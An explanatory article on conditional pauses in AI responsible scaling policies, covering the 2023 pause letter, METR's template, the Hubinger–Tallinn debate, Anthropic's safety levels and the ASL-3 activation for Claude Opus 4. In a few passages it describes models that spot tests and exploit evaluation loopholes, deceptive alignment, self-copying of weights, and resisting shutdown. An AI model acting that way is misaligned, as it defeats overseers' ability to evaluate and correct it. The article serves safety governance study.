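# Conditional pauses in responsible scaling policies and the safeguards needed to resume

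## Scaling policies and the 2023 debate over pausing AI

A responsible scaling policy (RSP, or scaling policy) is a document in which an AI developer states which dangerous capabilities it can handle with its present safeguards, and what it will do if one of its models exceeds them. Developers began to publish such policies in September 2023. Six months earlier, an open letter had asked all of them to immediately stop training their most powerful models for at least half a year, regardless of what any particular model could do. A scaling policy instead contains a conditional pause, in which the developer stops when tests show that a model is too dangerous for its present safeguards and resumes when the safeguards are sufficient.

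### Frontier training and the worry about safeguards

General-purpose AI models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. Developers feed the network vast amounts of text, images and other data, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its errors, so nobody programs the model's abilities by hand. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that this first stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. In a second stage, post-training, developers refine the model, for instance by rewarding outputs that people prefer. Scaling means training more capable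 models, mainly by using more computation, more data and better methods.

Anyone who copies a model's finished weights can run the model where the developer can't monitor it, and can remove its protections more easily than a customer who uses it through a website.

"Frontier" is a looser term. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), written in part by researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, applies it to models that come close to or exceed the average ability of the most capable existing ones, and that differ from other models in scale, design or mix of abilities. The paper warns that developers often fail to foresee the new abilities that such models gain during training. A company could therefore produce a model skilled in deception, hacking or weapons design without intending to. People might then misuse those skills. The model might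 also apply them harmfully without a malicious user, because its training had given it aims or habits that its developers did not intend, a failure researchers call misalignment.

Shevlane and colleagues used "extreme" to describe risks of damage on the order of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, or of a comparable disruption of political and social order. They cited a 2022 survey in which 36% of the AI researchers who responded thought AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war.

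More chips and data make a model more capable, but they don't make its weights harder to steal or help its developers predict how it will behave outside the laboratory. Engineers and researchers have to work on those problems separately from scaling, and in 2023 nobody could promise that they would solve them before more capable models were built.

### The open letter of March 2023

The best-known response to this worry came from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank whose founders include the physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. The central demand of its open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023, was that all AI laboratories stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable, and to include all key developers. If they could not arrange it quickly,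 governments were to impose a moratorium.

Fortune (2023) reported that more than 1,100 people signed in the first days, among them Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had not yet commented. The count on the institute's website later passed 31,000.

The letter proposed that laboratories and independent experts use the six months to write shared safety protocols, overseen by outside auditors. The protocols would be strict enough to make any system that followed them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Developers would meanwhile help policymakers set up regulators, track large concentrations of computing power, establish liability for harm and fund safety research.

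The Future of Life Institute published *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) nine days after the letter's date. Staff explained that they did not want to ban AI research in general or withdraw products already on the market. The pause would apply only to the handful of companies that could train anything larger than GPT-4. The staff suggested measuring "more powerful" by the total computation used in a training run and pausing runs above some threshold. They did not expect other countries to catch up in six months, and they conceded that the governance work they wanted would take longer than that.

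They cited the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA as a precedent. Biologists had halted certain experiments because of possible hazards. At the conference, they and government experts prohibited some of these experiments and designed rules for continuing the research safely.

The scientists at Asilomar produced rules for continuing their work, but the letter gave no test that a laboratory would have to pass before training its next model. It set a minimum length for the pause and described what people should do during it. It also offered the principle that developers should build powerful systems only once they are confident that the effects will be good and the risks manageable, but it did not specify who would judge this or on what evidence. Advocates of scaling policies soon made this gap central to their own case.

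In May 2023, Shevlane and colleagues proposed a version of the pause with a more definite trigger. Developers would base decisions about training on model evaluations, which test what a model can do and how it behaves. Before a large training run, a company would test weaker models for early warning signs and try to forecast the larger model's behavior and capabilities. It would test again at regular intervals during the run. Sufficiently worrying results would be grounds for delaying a planned run or pausing one under way. The company could then look for the cause, change its training methods or settle for a smaller model. Shevlane and colleagues also advised companies to have other projects ready for chips left idle by a pause, and to avoid promising customers or investors a particular model by a particular date.

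### What a scaling policy contains

ARC Evals, a team at the Alignment Research Center that tested AI models for dangerous abilities, turned this idea into a template for company policy in September 2023. The team became an independent non-profit called METR that December.

According to METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, a scaling policy specifies "what level of AI capabilities an AI developer is prepared to handle safely" with its current protective measures. It also specifies the conditions under which the developer would consider it too dangerous to continue deploying models or scaling until those measures improve. Deploying a model means making it available for use, including to the company's own staff. METR used "scaling" to cover better software tools, prompting and fine-tuning (further training on particular data) as well as larger training runs.

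METR thought that a good policy should have five components, each of which answers a question:

- Limits: what would the developer have to observe about a model's dangerous capabilities to conclude that further scaling is unsafe, or may well be?
- Protections: which of its present safeguards does it need in order to contain catastrophic risks?
- Evaluation: how will it catch early warnings that a model is nearing the limits?
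- Response: what will it do if a model passes the limits and it cannot strengthen the protections quickly?
- Accountability: how can outsiders check that the developer keeps its commitments, criticise them, and make sure that it does not rewrite them in haste or in secret?

The conditional pause is in the fourth component, where METR asks whether the developer is "prepared to pause further capability improvements until protective measures are sufficiently improved", and whether it will treat any dangerous model it already has with enough caution. The pause is a fallback that a developer would never have to use if its safeguards always stayed ahead of its models.

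METR illustrated the scheme with biological weapons. Someone with enough expertise in biology could probably build a dangerous weapon already, and a model that guided novices through laboratory protocols in detail would give many more people access to that expertise. Its developer would need to ensure that no user could get this kind of help from it and that no one could steal the weights. If the developer cannot prevent misuse, it must not deploy the model, even internally. If it cannot prevent theft, it must secure the weights as well as it can and develop no further models with such capabilities until its security is good enough. A company might therefore withhold a product for months while training continues, or have to stop training too.

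METR's second example was what it called autonomous replication and adaptation, an AI system's ability to acquire resources, copy itself and cope with obstacles it has not met before. Criminals or hostile states could use such a system as an unusually flexible computer worm. The developer would have to secure the weights against outsiders and possibly against the model itself, which might copy them to another machine. METR also considered capabilities, such as the potential to cause human extinction, for which adequate safeguards might require major advances in basic science. It suggested that a policy might commit the developer to pause indefinitely in those cases.

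METR hoped responsible scaling policies would win over both people who wanted a moratorium and people who thought it was far too early to worry. If "the evaluations are sufficiently accurate", development would halt only where dangerous capabilities appeared. The approach depends heavily on that condition, and METR acknowledged that the science of such tests was very new and that nobody could be sure of building tests that reliably catch early warnings without constantly raising false alarms.

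METR revised the page in October 2023 after some readers objected to the first version. They worried that people would see scaling policies as a good substitute for regulation, or conditional pauses as a good substitute for an immediate pause, if one could be achieved globally and reliably. In the revision, METR wrote that it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and did not intend scaling policies to replace regulation at any point. METR's staff disagreed with one another about pauses.

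### Safeguards and evaluations

Two of the three kinds of protective measures in a scaling policy are security of the model weights and prevention of misuse through the developer's own service. A company can help secure the weights by letting only employees in certain roles access the files. It can help prevent misuse with a filter that detects and blocks requests for help with a biological weapon. Neither kind can replace the other, because a filter on the company's servers does not stop a thief from running stolen weights elsewhere, and even perfect security for the weights does not stop a customer from asking dangerous questions.

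The third kind is assurance that the model itself behaves safely, including when nobody is trying to misuse it. Researchers might, for example, use interpretability, the study of a network's inner workings, to show that the model is unlikely to take certain catastrophic actions. In 2023, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, listed such a demonstration among the assurance methods that were still unsolved research problems.

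Developers need two kinds of test to know which safeguards a model requires and whether they have them. A capability evaluation tests whether a model could do a dangerous task if it tried, such as copying itself to another company's servers. A safety evaluation tests whether, and in what circumstances, the model would try to do something dangerous, such as talking people out of shutting it down. Shevlane and colleagues call the second kind "alignment evaluations".

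Testers can trust a reassuring result from a capability evaluation more than one from a safety evaluation. In a capability evaluation, they can train the model on the task, and if it still fails after competent training, that is fairly good evidence that it lacks the ability. Training doesn't help in a safety evaluation because it changes the default behaviour that testers want to measure. They have to observe the model's ordinary behaviour, and a model that can recognise a test may behave well only during the test. This difficulty has grown since 2023. Bengio and colleagues found in early 2026 that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so developers could miss dangerous capabilities as well as dangerous tendencies.

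Shevlane and colleagues offered a rule of thumb for combining capability and alignment evaluations. Developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, assuming it is misused or misaligned. Capability evaluations alone can therefore be enough to classify a model as highly dangerous. To deploy such a model, a developer would need very strong controls against misuse and very strong assurance from alignment evaluations that it will behave as intended. A conditional pause would therefore start mainly because of capability evaluations, which are better understood, while the decision to end it may rest on the weaker alignment evaluations.

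### The first policies

Anthropic published the first scaling policy in September 2023 and credited ARC Evals with originating the approach. In the policy, Anthropic accepted that it might have to pause training temporarily if its scaling outpaced its safety procedures. Other developers followed with policies such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish policies of this type. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had one in December 2025. Nine of the twelve had included conditions for halting a model's deployment, and eight had included conditions for halting its development.

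## The argument that a scaling policy is a pause with an exit condition

In October 2023, a month after Anthropic published its scaling policy, Evan Hubinger argued that people who wanted a pause should campaign for such policies. He began *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023) by declaring a conflict of interest, as he was a research scientist at Anthropic and had helped draft its policy. Before joining Anthropic, he spent three years at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI.

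Hubinger welcomed the pause campaign because it built public support for regulation, but he complained that the campaigners had no coherent policy. A company or government that wanted to do what they asked would not know what it was agreeing to, especially when it could resume.

### Hubinger's premises

Hubinger reasoned that someone who advocates a pause presumably has in mind a condition that would have to be met before scaling resumed. A scaling policy is a place to write such conditions down, so the advocate should press for that condition to be included, both in the policies companies adopt voluntarily and in any that governments impose.

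Someone who calls for a pause with no condition for ending it is asking for a stop, which is a different demand. Hubinger sympathised with that demand but did not think it realistic yet. A stop would require companies and governments to give up value they already had, whereas a scaling policy would require them to give up only value they might have in future. A stop is also not visibly linked to any specific danger, and it offers campaigners no early victories. He thought that even people who want a full stop would do best to pursue it through scaling policies, by asking for thresholds that are practically impossible to meet.

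The argument describes the form of a pause but doesn't specify how strict it must be. It applies both to a policy that lets a developer resume after a week of testing and to one that holds the developer back for fifty years. It assumes that advocates can state their condition in advance, precisely enough for a policy. Someone might want scaling to resume once scientists broadly understand how to build very capable systems without a large risk of human extinction, but nobody in 2023 could have turned that condition into a test. The argument also assumes that whoever adopts the policy will keep to it when stopping becomes expensive.

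### From voluntary commitments to a final gate

Hubinger also described one way scaling policies might lead to a good outcome, but he did not expect it to happen by default.

The argument starts with companies that adopt scaling policies voluntarily. While models are fairly weak, the companies rely almost entirely on capability evaluations, which show that a model could not take over from humans even if it tried. Safety evaluations then mostly concern security and misuse. The companies admit in their policies that nobody knows what measurement would show that a model that might be capable of a takeover is safe.

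Governments then use the voluntary system as the basis for binding rules. By the time they have to specify the missing measurement, researchers have worked out understanding-based evaluations, which a model passes only if its developers understand its inner workings well enough to rule out hidden dangers. One such danger is deceptive alignment, in which a model with aims of its own behaves well during training so that its developers will not change it. Governments make the evaluation compulsory for every model that might be capable of a takeover. A developer that does not understand its model well enough to pass has to stop scaling until it does, which leads developers to move resources from scaling to interpretability.

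Hubinger's reasons for starting with companies were mostly political. He thought governments know what to do when 80% of an industry has accepted a safety standard and the other 20% is going ahead without it. Early commitments, even with gaps, would give campaigners successes to build on, and he believed that political influence grows with success. Like METR, he also thought that people who doubted the danger would have little to object to.

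Hubinger wanted each policy to include capability evaluations that involve fine-tuning, and evidence that the company would run them properly, for instance by using an external auditor. He also wanted "an explicitly empty hole" where the safety evaluation for takeover-capable models would later go. That request is odd in an argument for concreteness, because for the models that worried him most, the policy would specify when the developer must stop but leave open what would let it resume.

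### Other cases for a conditional pause

Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, supported scaling policies even though he would have preferred an immediate worldwide pause. In *We're Not Ready* (2023), he disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. He put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI at between 10% and 90% if developers built sufficiently advanced systems soon and on roughly the present course.

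Karnofsky wrote that if everyone shared his views, regulators around the world would halt general improvements in AI beyond the state of the art. They would also halt algorithmic research that contributed to such improvements, and production of the hardware most useful for large training runs. The pause would end when it was clear how to advance somewhat further with negligible risk of catastrophe, and would begin again before anyone went past that point. Developers might alternate between pauses and small steps for decades.

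Karnofsky did have a condition for resuming, as Hubinger assumes. But his pause would start immediately, and developers would have to meet the condition before every further step, not only after a worrying test result as under a scaling policy. Someone can therefore agree with Hubinger about exit conditions and still disagree with him about when the pause should begin.

Karnofsky settled for scaling policies because he doubted that he could build a big coalition for the pause he wanted. People who thought the risks were remote, or manageable, or less important than keeping the United States ahead, could still agree that some test results would justify stopping, even if they disagreed about whether anything else would. He also feared that a campaign for an immediate pause might produce only a partial one. If governments banned large training runs for a while but let chip production and algorithmic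 research continue, progress could be extraordinarily fast once the ban ended. He guessed tentatively that a US law freezing training runs at their current scale would probably be good if the public broadly supported it, but that a pause by executive order would be bad if the next administration was likely to overturn it.

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluations team wrote the template for scaling policies, argued in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023) that these policies are valuable because they create urgency. A company that has promised to pause unless its security meets a certain standard has a reason to start improving it now, and a pause becomes more likely if it can't do so in time. Christiano thought the safest course in an ideal world would be to pause immediately, but he considered the risk at the time low enough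 that a company could defend continuing if it had a good plan for detecting and responding to danger.

He estimated that very good policies could cut the risk perhaps tenfold. When a reader called that figure wild, he explained that he was imagining international coordination to regulate AI, since he did not regard voluntary policies as a substitute for regulation. He would have had significant reservations about voluntary policies if he had believed they made regulation harder to get.

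Other advocates of conditional pauses argued that a later pause would give safety researchers more capable models to study, and that governments may be willing to sustain it for longer if evidence of danger has built up by then. They conceded that a flat ban above a certain size is easier to explain and harder to game.

A developer that stops alone may lose ground to rivals whose models are just as dangerous. *Coordinated pausing* (2023), by Alaga and Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), therefore proposes that several developers pause when one of them finds dangerous capabilities in a model. A developer whose model fails a set of dangerous-capability tests stops training it, holds back similar models, restricts access to those already deployed and stops publishing related research. Other developers learn of the result and do the same with their own similar models. The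 first developer then contains the model, finds out why it failed, tries to make it safer and adds controls on its use. The developers resume only once the model reaches a safety threshold.

Alaga and Schuett called that threshold and the danger threshold that starts the pause two sides of the same coin. They suggested setting the safety threshold higher, so that a model might have to pass harder and more varied tests to end the pause than the ones it had failed. They did not think anyone could reduce the decision to a formula, and expected that whoever made it would need discretion. They compared four arrangements:

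| Arrangement | Who runs the tests | Who enforces the pause | Who decides when to resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers, third parties or both | Nobody; public pressure and whistleblowers | Each developer |
| Pausing agreement | An auditor | The other developers, through contractual penalties | The developers together |
| Mutual auditor | One auditor for all of them | The auditor | The auditor |
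| Legal requirement | An auditor | A regulator | The regulator |

Most company policies resemble the first row, which Alaga and Schuett liked least. They thought a mutual auditor best combined public benefit with feasibility, and they wanted legal requirements eventually. But an agreement between competitors to halt work might violate American or European antitrust law, although having a third party pass on the warnings could reduce that risk. A leading company might also trigger a pause dishonestly to delay its competitors.

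### Whether a pause is the vaguer demand

Hubinger claimed that nobody liked or was advocating the six-month pause. Jaan Tallinn, of the institute that had proposed it, replied that he was very willing to defend it. Hubinger asked how much longer than six months the pause would last and when, if ever, it would end. Tallinn conceded that the criteria for ending it, once worked out, might well resemble scaling policies. He wanted the pause to hold until globally acceptable policies were in place.

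Anthony Aguirre, also of the Future of Life Institute, proposed an exit condition in a comment under Hubinger's post. He wrote that nobody should lift the pause without an affirmative demonstration that the risk had gone. Another commenter, Greg Colbourn, found it enraging to read that companies did not know how to respond to the campaign. He wrote that they could stop building bigger models, and everyone could work out later whether, when and how to restart. Colbourn is right that a company can stop without a restart date, but it may well need one before it agrees to stop, which was Hubinger's practical concern.

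The six-month pause had a clearer start than any scaling policy, because it is far easier to check how much computation a training run used than whether a model could help someone build a weapon. But its end was less clear. For models below the level of takeover risk, a scaling policy can specify both the test result that stops a developer and the security the developer needs before continuing, so Hubinger's charge that the pause was vague has some force.

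The advantage mostly disappears for models capable of takeover. The safety evaluation that Hubinger left unspecified and the demonstration that Aguirre called for both require developers to prove that scaling is safe, and in 2023 there was no agreed form of proof. Hubinger could answer that he had been open about this, and that no other plan had a reliable safety evaluation either. That is a fair defence of his plan, but it applies equally to the campaigners he had criticised for vagueness.

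### Scaling as the default

A more substantial disagreement is over what developers may do in the meantime. Under a scaling policy, they continue until a test result gives them a reason to stop. Tallinn objected that this builds in two assumptions and makes them look legitimate. One is that near-term scaling, before a model triggers any test, poses a trivial risk of human extinction. The other is that models will be able to trigger the tests for a substantial period before they are able to end humanity.

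Hubinger agreed that the assumption about near-term scaling was "mostly baked in" and was happy to accept it. He would be very surprised if the next generation of models posed a substantial risk of extinction. He thought that if it did, it was mostly too late already, because no government had anything close to the necessary rules. He thought it was better to plan for somewhat later models, where companies would also resist less.

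Tallinn shared the intuition that the next generation was probably safe. But he did not trust his own or anyone else's intuition enough to put the risk for every tenfold increase in computation below 1%, and 1% of the world's population is about 80 million people.

Hubinger was less confident about the period between warning and catastrophe. In theory, developers can set a threshold at any level, so there must be a level that is safe in itself but unsafe to scale beyond, though it is difficult to identify in advance. Dangerous capabilities tend to rise together, which gives testers many early signs to look for but also means several dangers could arrive at once. He suggested running the tests repeatedly while the next model is in training and strictly limiting how far developers may scale beyond the last model they have shown to be safe.

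The tests might also miss capabilities a model already has. Hubinger had written that developers could run capability evaluations "reliably and robustly" with fine-tuning and careful engineering. David Krueger, an AI researcher, strongly disagreed in a comment on the post. He pointed out that new techniques for drawing out a model's abilities appear unpredictably, and that a model connected to other software may do things it could not do alone. Hubinger conceded that his statement was probably too strong, but he expected the problem to be manageable, especially if a company kept its largest model mostly in-house.

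Aguirre wanted to reverse the default. He argued that a pause should not be presumed temporary, because it may prove impossible to make the next generation of models safe, and that developers should have to show outside organisations that scaling is safe before they proceed. An exit condition does not settle this dispute, since both sides can accept the same one. They disagree about who should bear the risk when nobody knows whether a model is safe. A scaling policy exposes the public to dangers that go undetected, while a moratorium denies developers and their customers the benefits of models that might have been harmless. Hubinger's case for the scaling policy rests on his judgement that the next generation was very unlikely to be catastrophic. That judgement has held so far, but it was a forecast about particular models and gives no general reason to prefer one default to the other.

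### Competition with a moratorium

Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, of the AI company Conjecture, thought that support for scaling policies was doing harm. *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023) claimed that many people concerned about AI safety privately believed in stopping all progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can match humans across most kinds of intellectual work. It argued that because these people endorsed scaling policies much more loudly than they voiced that belief, politicians and investors concluded that hardly anyone wanted a stop. Leahy and Alfour called this lying, whether or not anyone had stated a falsehood, and called Christiano's "the loudest silence".

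Christiano replied that he had never hidden his views and often pointed out that building AI later and more slowly would reduce the risk of catastrophe. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the non-profit Redwood Research, called the post misleading. He argued that it treated a pause in scaling as equivalent to a pause in all AI progress, when many people doubted that stopping large training runs would achieve much while chips and algorithms kept improving. He added that it was technically hard to work out which kind of pause would be better than well-implemented scaling policies, and that this was a major reason people did not simply declare that a pause would be better.

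Hubinger wrote that if he had a magic button that would stop all progress towards AGI for fifty years, he would press it, but he did not think scientists should have to call for a general pause. In his view, it helped the climate movement when scientists affirmed that climate change was a real danger, but hurt it when campaigners pressed them to endorse shrinking the economy. A reader on another forum argued by comparison that someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can campaign for $15 without being dishonest, provided they don't conceal their preference for $20.

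The charge of lying is weak against Karnofsky and Christiano, who both published their view that a well-enforced global pause would reduce risk further. Leahy and Alfour's political claim does not depend on anyone having lied, because even candid support for a compromise can make the alternative look extreme. They cited Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who they said had used his company's policy to portray a moratorium as extreme. In the same month, Amodei told an interviewer that the policy "doesn't slow you down except where it's absolutely necessary". Critics quoted this remark under Hubinger's post.

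Neither side had much evidence about the political effect. Leahy and Alfour relied on what people had told them in meetings. Christiano relied on his impression that people with more policy experience expected scaling policies to help regulation. He had also mostly seen companies discuss such policies when they would probably have done less otherwise.

### Voluntary policies and regulation

Aguirre had also objected to letting the company decide when a pause ends. A developer that pauses until it believes its models are safe still faces the competitive pressures that drive scaling, which give it reason to avoid pausing and, once paused, to resume as soon as possible. A precise resumption condition does not remove those pressures, and a company that interprets its own condition has a motive to do so generously.

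Greenblatt returned to this point in early 2025, in a review under Hubinger's original post. He found the post mostly reasonable in retrospect but thought Hubinger should have said directly that voluntary commitments were unlikely to make a company pause on its own until it reached a broadly reasonable level of safety. He thought the phrase "pauses done right" was wrong for voluntary scaling policies but could be roughly right for policies imposed by government regulation, ideally international.

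He had also become more pessimistic about the plan itself. If very capable AI arrived soon, he thought it unlikely that 80% of companies would have reasonable policies in time. Even Anthropic had not yet specified requirements for ASL-4, the next tier of safeguards. He did not expect lasting regulation soon either. The EU's AI Act came closest, but he doubted that the EU had enough leverage over technology companies to make it last.

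Hubinger answered that he had emphasised regulation about as strongly as he could, since governments step in early in his success story. Greenblatt agreed about the body of the post but still objected to the title. Hubinger's central argument for writing down an exit condition works equally well for a company's promise and for a law. The distinction matters because a company can rewrite its own policy but cannot repeal a law.

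According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), the companies' policies did later serve as a foundation for California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. But in February 2026 Anthropic substantially rewrote its policy, and Karnofsky maintained that the intention had never been to promise a pause regardless of what competitors did.

In 2023, Hubinger told a critic that the conditions under which Anthropic committed to pausing were "very clear". In a comment under the announcement of the 2026 version, another critic quoted his words as evidence that the company had made an unconditional commitment. Hubinger replied that he had been defending the clarity of the text, and that nobody in the earlier exchange had raised the possibility of Anthropic changing it.

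## How capability thresholds start a pause

The pause clause that Hubinger called very clear is a single sentence in version 1.0 of the policy, where Anthropic (2023) committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to scale outstripped its ability to follow the matching safety procedures. The rest of the document explains which models need which procedures, how the company will notice that it is about to build a more dangerous model, and what it will do then.

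### The AI Safety Levels

Anthropic sorted models and their safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels American laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. ASL-1 covers models that obviously could not cause a catastrophe, such as a chess program. ASL-2 covers models with early signs of dangerous abilities, such as a model that gives information about biological weapons but is too unreliable to be useful in practice. Anthropic put Claude 2, its best model at the time, in ASL-2. An ASL-3 model would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or show early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic left ASL-4 undefined but promised to define it before training any ASL-3 model.

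Each level requires containment measures for a developer to possess the model and deployment measures before anyone uses it. At ASL-3, the containment measures mostly protect the weights from theft. As in METR's template, the developer stops training if containment measures are missing, but only delays the release if just the deployment measures are missing.

Under Anthropic's policy, a model counted as ASL-3 if it already had one of the dangerous abilities, or could gain one through further training and better tools for less than 1% of the original training cost. The model's refusals did not affect this classification, because a thief could train them away within that budget. Anthropic also could not excuse a dangerous model by pointing to rivals' equally dangerous ones, because it measured the added risk against a world without those rival models.

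Anthropic set a numerical trigger for self-copying. It listed five sample tasks, including writing a simple computer worm and adding a feature to an open-source program, each meant to take a human expert two to eight hours. A model passed a task by succeeding at least once in ten tries, and passing half the tasks triggered ASL-3. The misuse trigger had no numerical threshold and required only that the model substantially increase the risk compared with search engines and textbooks. Anthropic was still working out how to measure that with biosecurity experts. Hubinger's description therefore fits the self-copying trigger much better than the misuse trigger, which was the one that later mattered. He also thought the conditions and safeguards, however clear, were insufficient to prevent an existential catastrophe.

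### Effective compute and the safety buffer

Thorough tests take time and usually require fine-tuning, so a developer cannot run them continuously while a model trains. Anthropic promised to run them after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even during a training run, and every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and new tools.

Effective compute is roughly the amount of computation that training a model would have taken without improvements in training methods. If a better algorithm needs only 10 units of computation to achieve what used to take 40, the resulting model has an effective compute of 40. Anthropic proposed estimating effective compute from the model's measured performance, such as how well it predicts text it has not seen.

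A model could become dangerous between two tests, so Anthropic designed the tests to give an early warning. It aimed for a sixfold safety buffer in effective compute between the warning level and the dangerous level. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at an effective compute of D, so that the tests give a warning from D/6 upwards. In the worst case, the model is just below D/6 at one test and triggers no warning. By the next test, its effective compute has quadrupled to almost two-thirds of D. That test gives a warning while the model's effective compute can still grow by a factor of 1.5 before the model is dangerous. Without a buffer, a model just below D at one test could reach almost 4D before the next test detected the danger.

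A later version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) estimated that the effective compute of leading models had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. At that rate, a fourfold increase takes a little under five months and a sixfold increase about six months, so going from fourfold to sixfold takes about six weeks. A large training run concentrates its growth in a shorter period and would use up the buffer faster.

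The calculation assumes that testers know how far below the dangerous level a given score is. Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure in October 2024 because the science of evaluations was not mature enough to determine how large the buffer should be.

### What a warning sets off

If a test gave a warning and the next level's containment measures were ready, Anthropic would activate them and continue training. Otherwise it would pause training and investigate, with three possible outcomes:

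- The test was too cautious and the model is not close to the next level. Anthropic writes new tests, updates the policy with its board's approval and continues.
- The model is close to the next level. Training stays paused until Anthropic has put the containment measures in place and defined the level after that.
- The model has already passed the threshold. Anthropic immediately locks down access to the weights, and senior staff, including the chief executive, decide whether to delete them.

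A model that caused a pause would not go on sale either. Customers would keep their existing models, and Anthropic promised to plan its finances so it could afford the interruption. If a model already on sale turned out to be more capable than tests had shown, the company would stop supplying it to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks. It expected to have to withdraw a model only rarely.

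### How long a pause lasts

Under these rules a warning leads to a lasting pause only if the safeguards are late. If T is the date on which a test shows that a model has reached the trigger, and S is the date on which the required safeguards are ready, then

length of pause = max(0, S − T).

A hypothetical developer's next model will become dangerous in month 12 of a project if training continues at a steady pace. In this example, testing is instantaneous, and a buffer brings the warning forward by six months.

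| | Safeguards ready in month 10 | Safeguards ready in month 15 |
|---|---|---|
| No buffer: warning in month 12 | No pause | 3 months |
| Buffer: warning in month 6 | 4 months | 9 months |

For any given S, the buffer makes the pause longer, but it ensures that the developer never has a dangerous model it cannot protect. Without the buffer, a developer whose safeguards are late would have such a model from month 12 to month 15. With the buffer, the model stays well short of dangerous throughout the pause and needs another six months of growth after training resumes to become dangerous. The table holds S fixed, but a developer warned in month 6 may move more people to security and finish the safeguards sooner. To avoid pausing at all, it would have to finish them by month 6.

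A critic in an early online discussion of the policy doubted that Anthropic would ever have to pause. In the critic's view, the security conditions were a checklist of things the company already planned to do and could complete whenever it wanted. The work would be expensive, but the critic could not imagine Anthropic wanting to keep scaling and being unable to. The critic compared the policy to OpenAI's promise to spend a substantial share of its computing power on alignment research, which it would be misleading to call a conditional pause.

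One defender conceded that Anthropic could always complete the list with enough time and effort, which made it a relatively weak commitment to pause. But the company had committed to having the security in place before the ASL-3 model. Another replied that conditional pauses work this way by design. A company that meets the standard early enough doesn't need to pause, which rewards it for starting early. Participants set up a prediction market on whether the security requirements would stop Anthropic for at least a month, and at one point the market probability was 35%.

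The critic was right that Anthropic largely controlled S, but a pause could still happen because a company can be certain to finish a task and still finish it late. The defenders' reading also fits Christiano's argument about urgency. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* likewise described the system as an incentive to solve safety problems so that scaling could continue.

The critic's complaint about the word "pause" is harder to answer. A company may avoid pausing because it worked hard to meet a demanding standard in time, or because it set itself an easy one. Outsiders can't tell which from the lack of a pause, so they have to judge the standard itself.

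### Claude Opus 4 and the activation of ASL-3

Anthropic first applied its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Version 1.0 of the policy had kept a model at ASL-2 until a test gave a warning, but version 2.2, which was in force by then, required Anthropic to make a case that the model was far enough below each threshold. If Anthropic could not make that case for a threshold, it had to treat the model as having crossed it. The relevant threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

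The test closest to that threshold was an uplift trial, which compares what people achieve with and without a model's help. Anthropic described it in the system card, or testing report, for Claude Opus 4 and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, while others also had a Claude model without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

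The internet group scored 25% on average, the group with Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and the group with Opus 4 scored 63%, or 2.53 times as much as the internet group. Anthropic had decided beforehand that a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 or more would mean significant additional risk. Opus 4 was therefore within the acceptable range, and every participant's plan contained critical failures. But Anthropic considered the result too close to the limit to rule out ASL-3. That seems sensible for such small groups. Both the 25% and the 63% had a margin of 13 percentage points, and if those margins describe the uncertainty in the averages, the true ratio could be from about 1.3 to 6.3.

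Other evidence was mixed. Anthropic had decided that a score above 80% on two long virology tasks would rule ASL-3 in and a score below 50% would rule it out. Opus 4 scored 83% on one and 72% on the other. Biosecurity specialists who questioned the model for three days found that it substantially increased risk in parts of the process, but also made errors that would have caused many attackers to fail. On a set of 33 questions about biological weapons, Opus 4 beat experts on 17, one fewer than its predecessor and well short of the 27 that would have caused concern. Anthropic was confident that the model did not need ASL-4 safeguards.

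Anthropic activated ASL-3 protections for Opus 4 without ever establishing that the model had crossed the ASL-3 threshold. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company called the step precautionary and wrote that it was still evaluating whether the model needed the stronger safeguards. If the model did not need them, Anthropic might return to the previous safeguards.

The safeguards were ready, so no pause followed. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had stayed below the threshold but had improved on tasks related to biological weapons. After its release, Anthropic decided to prepare ASL-3 safeguards for its next top model whether or not tests required them. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that this let the company develop and refine the safeguards "before we needed them".

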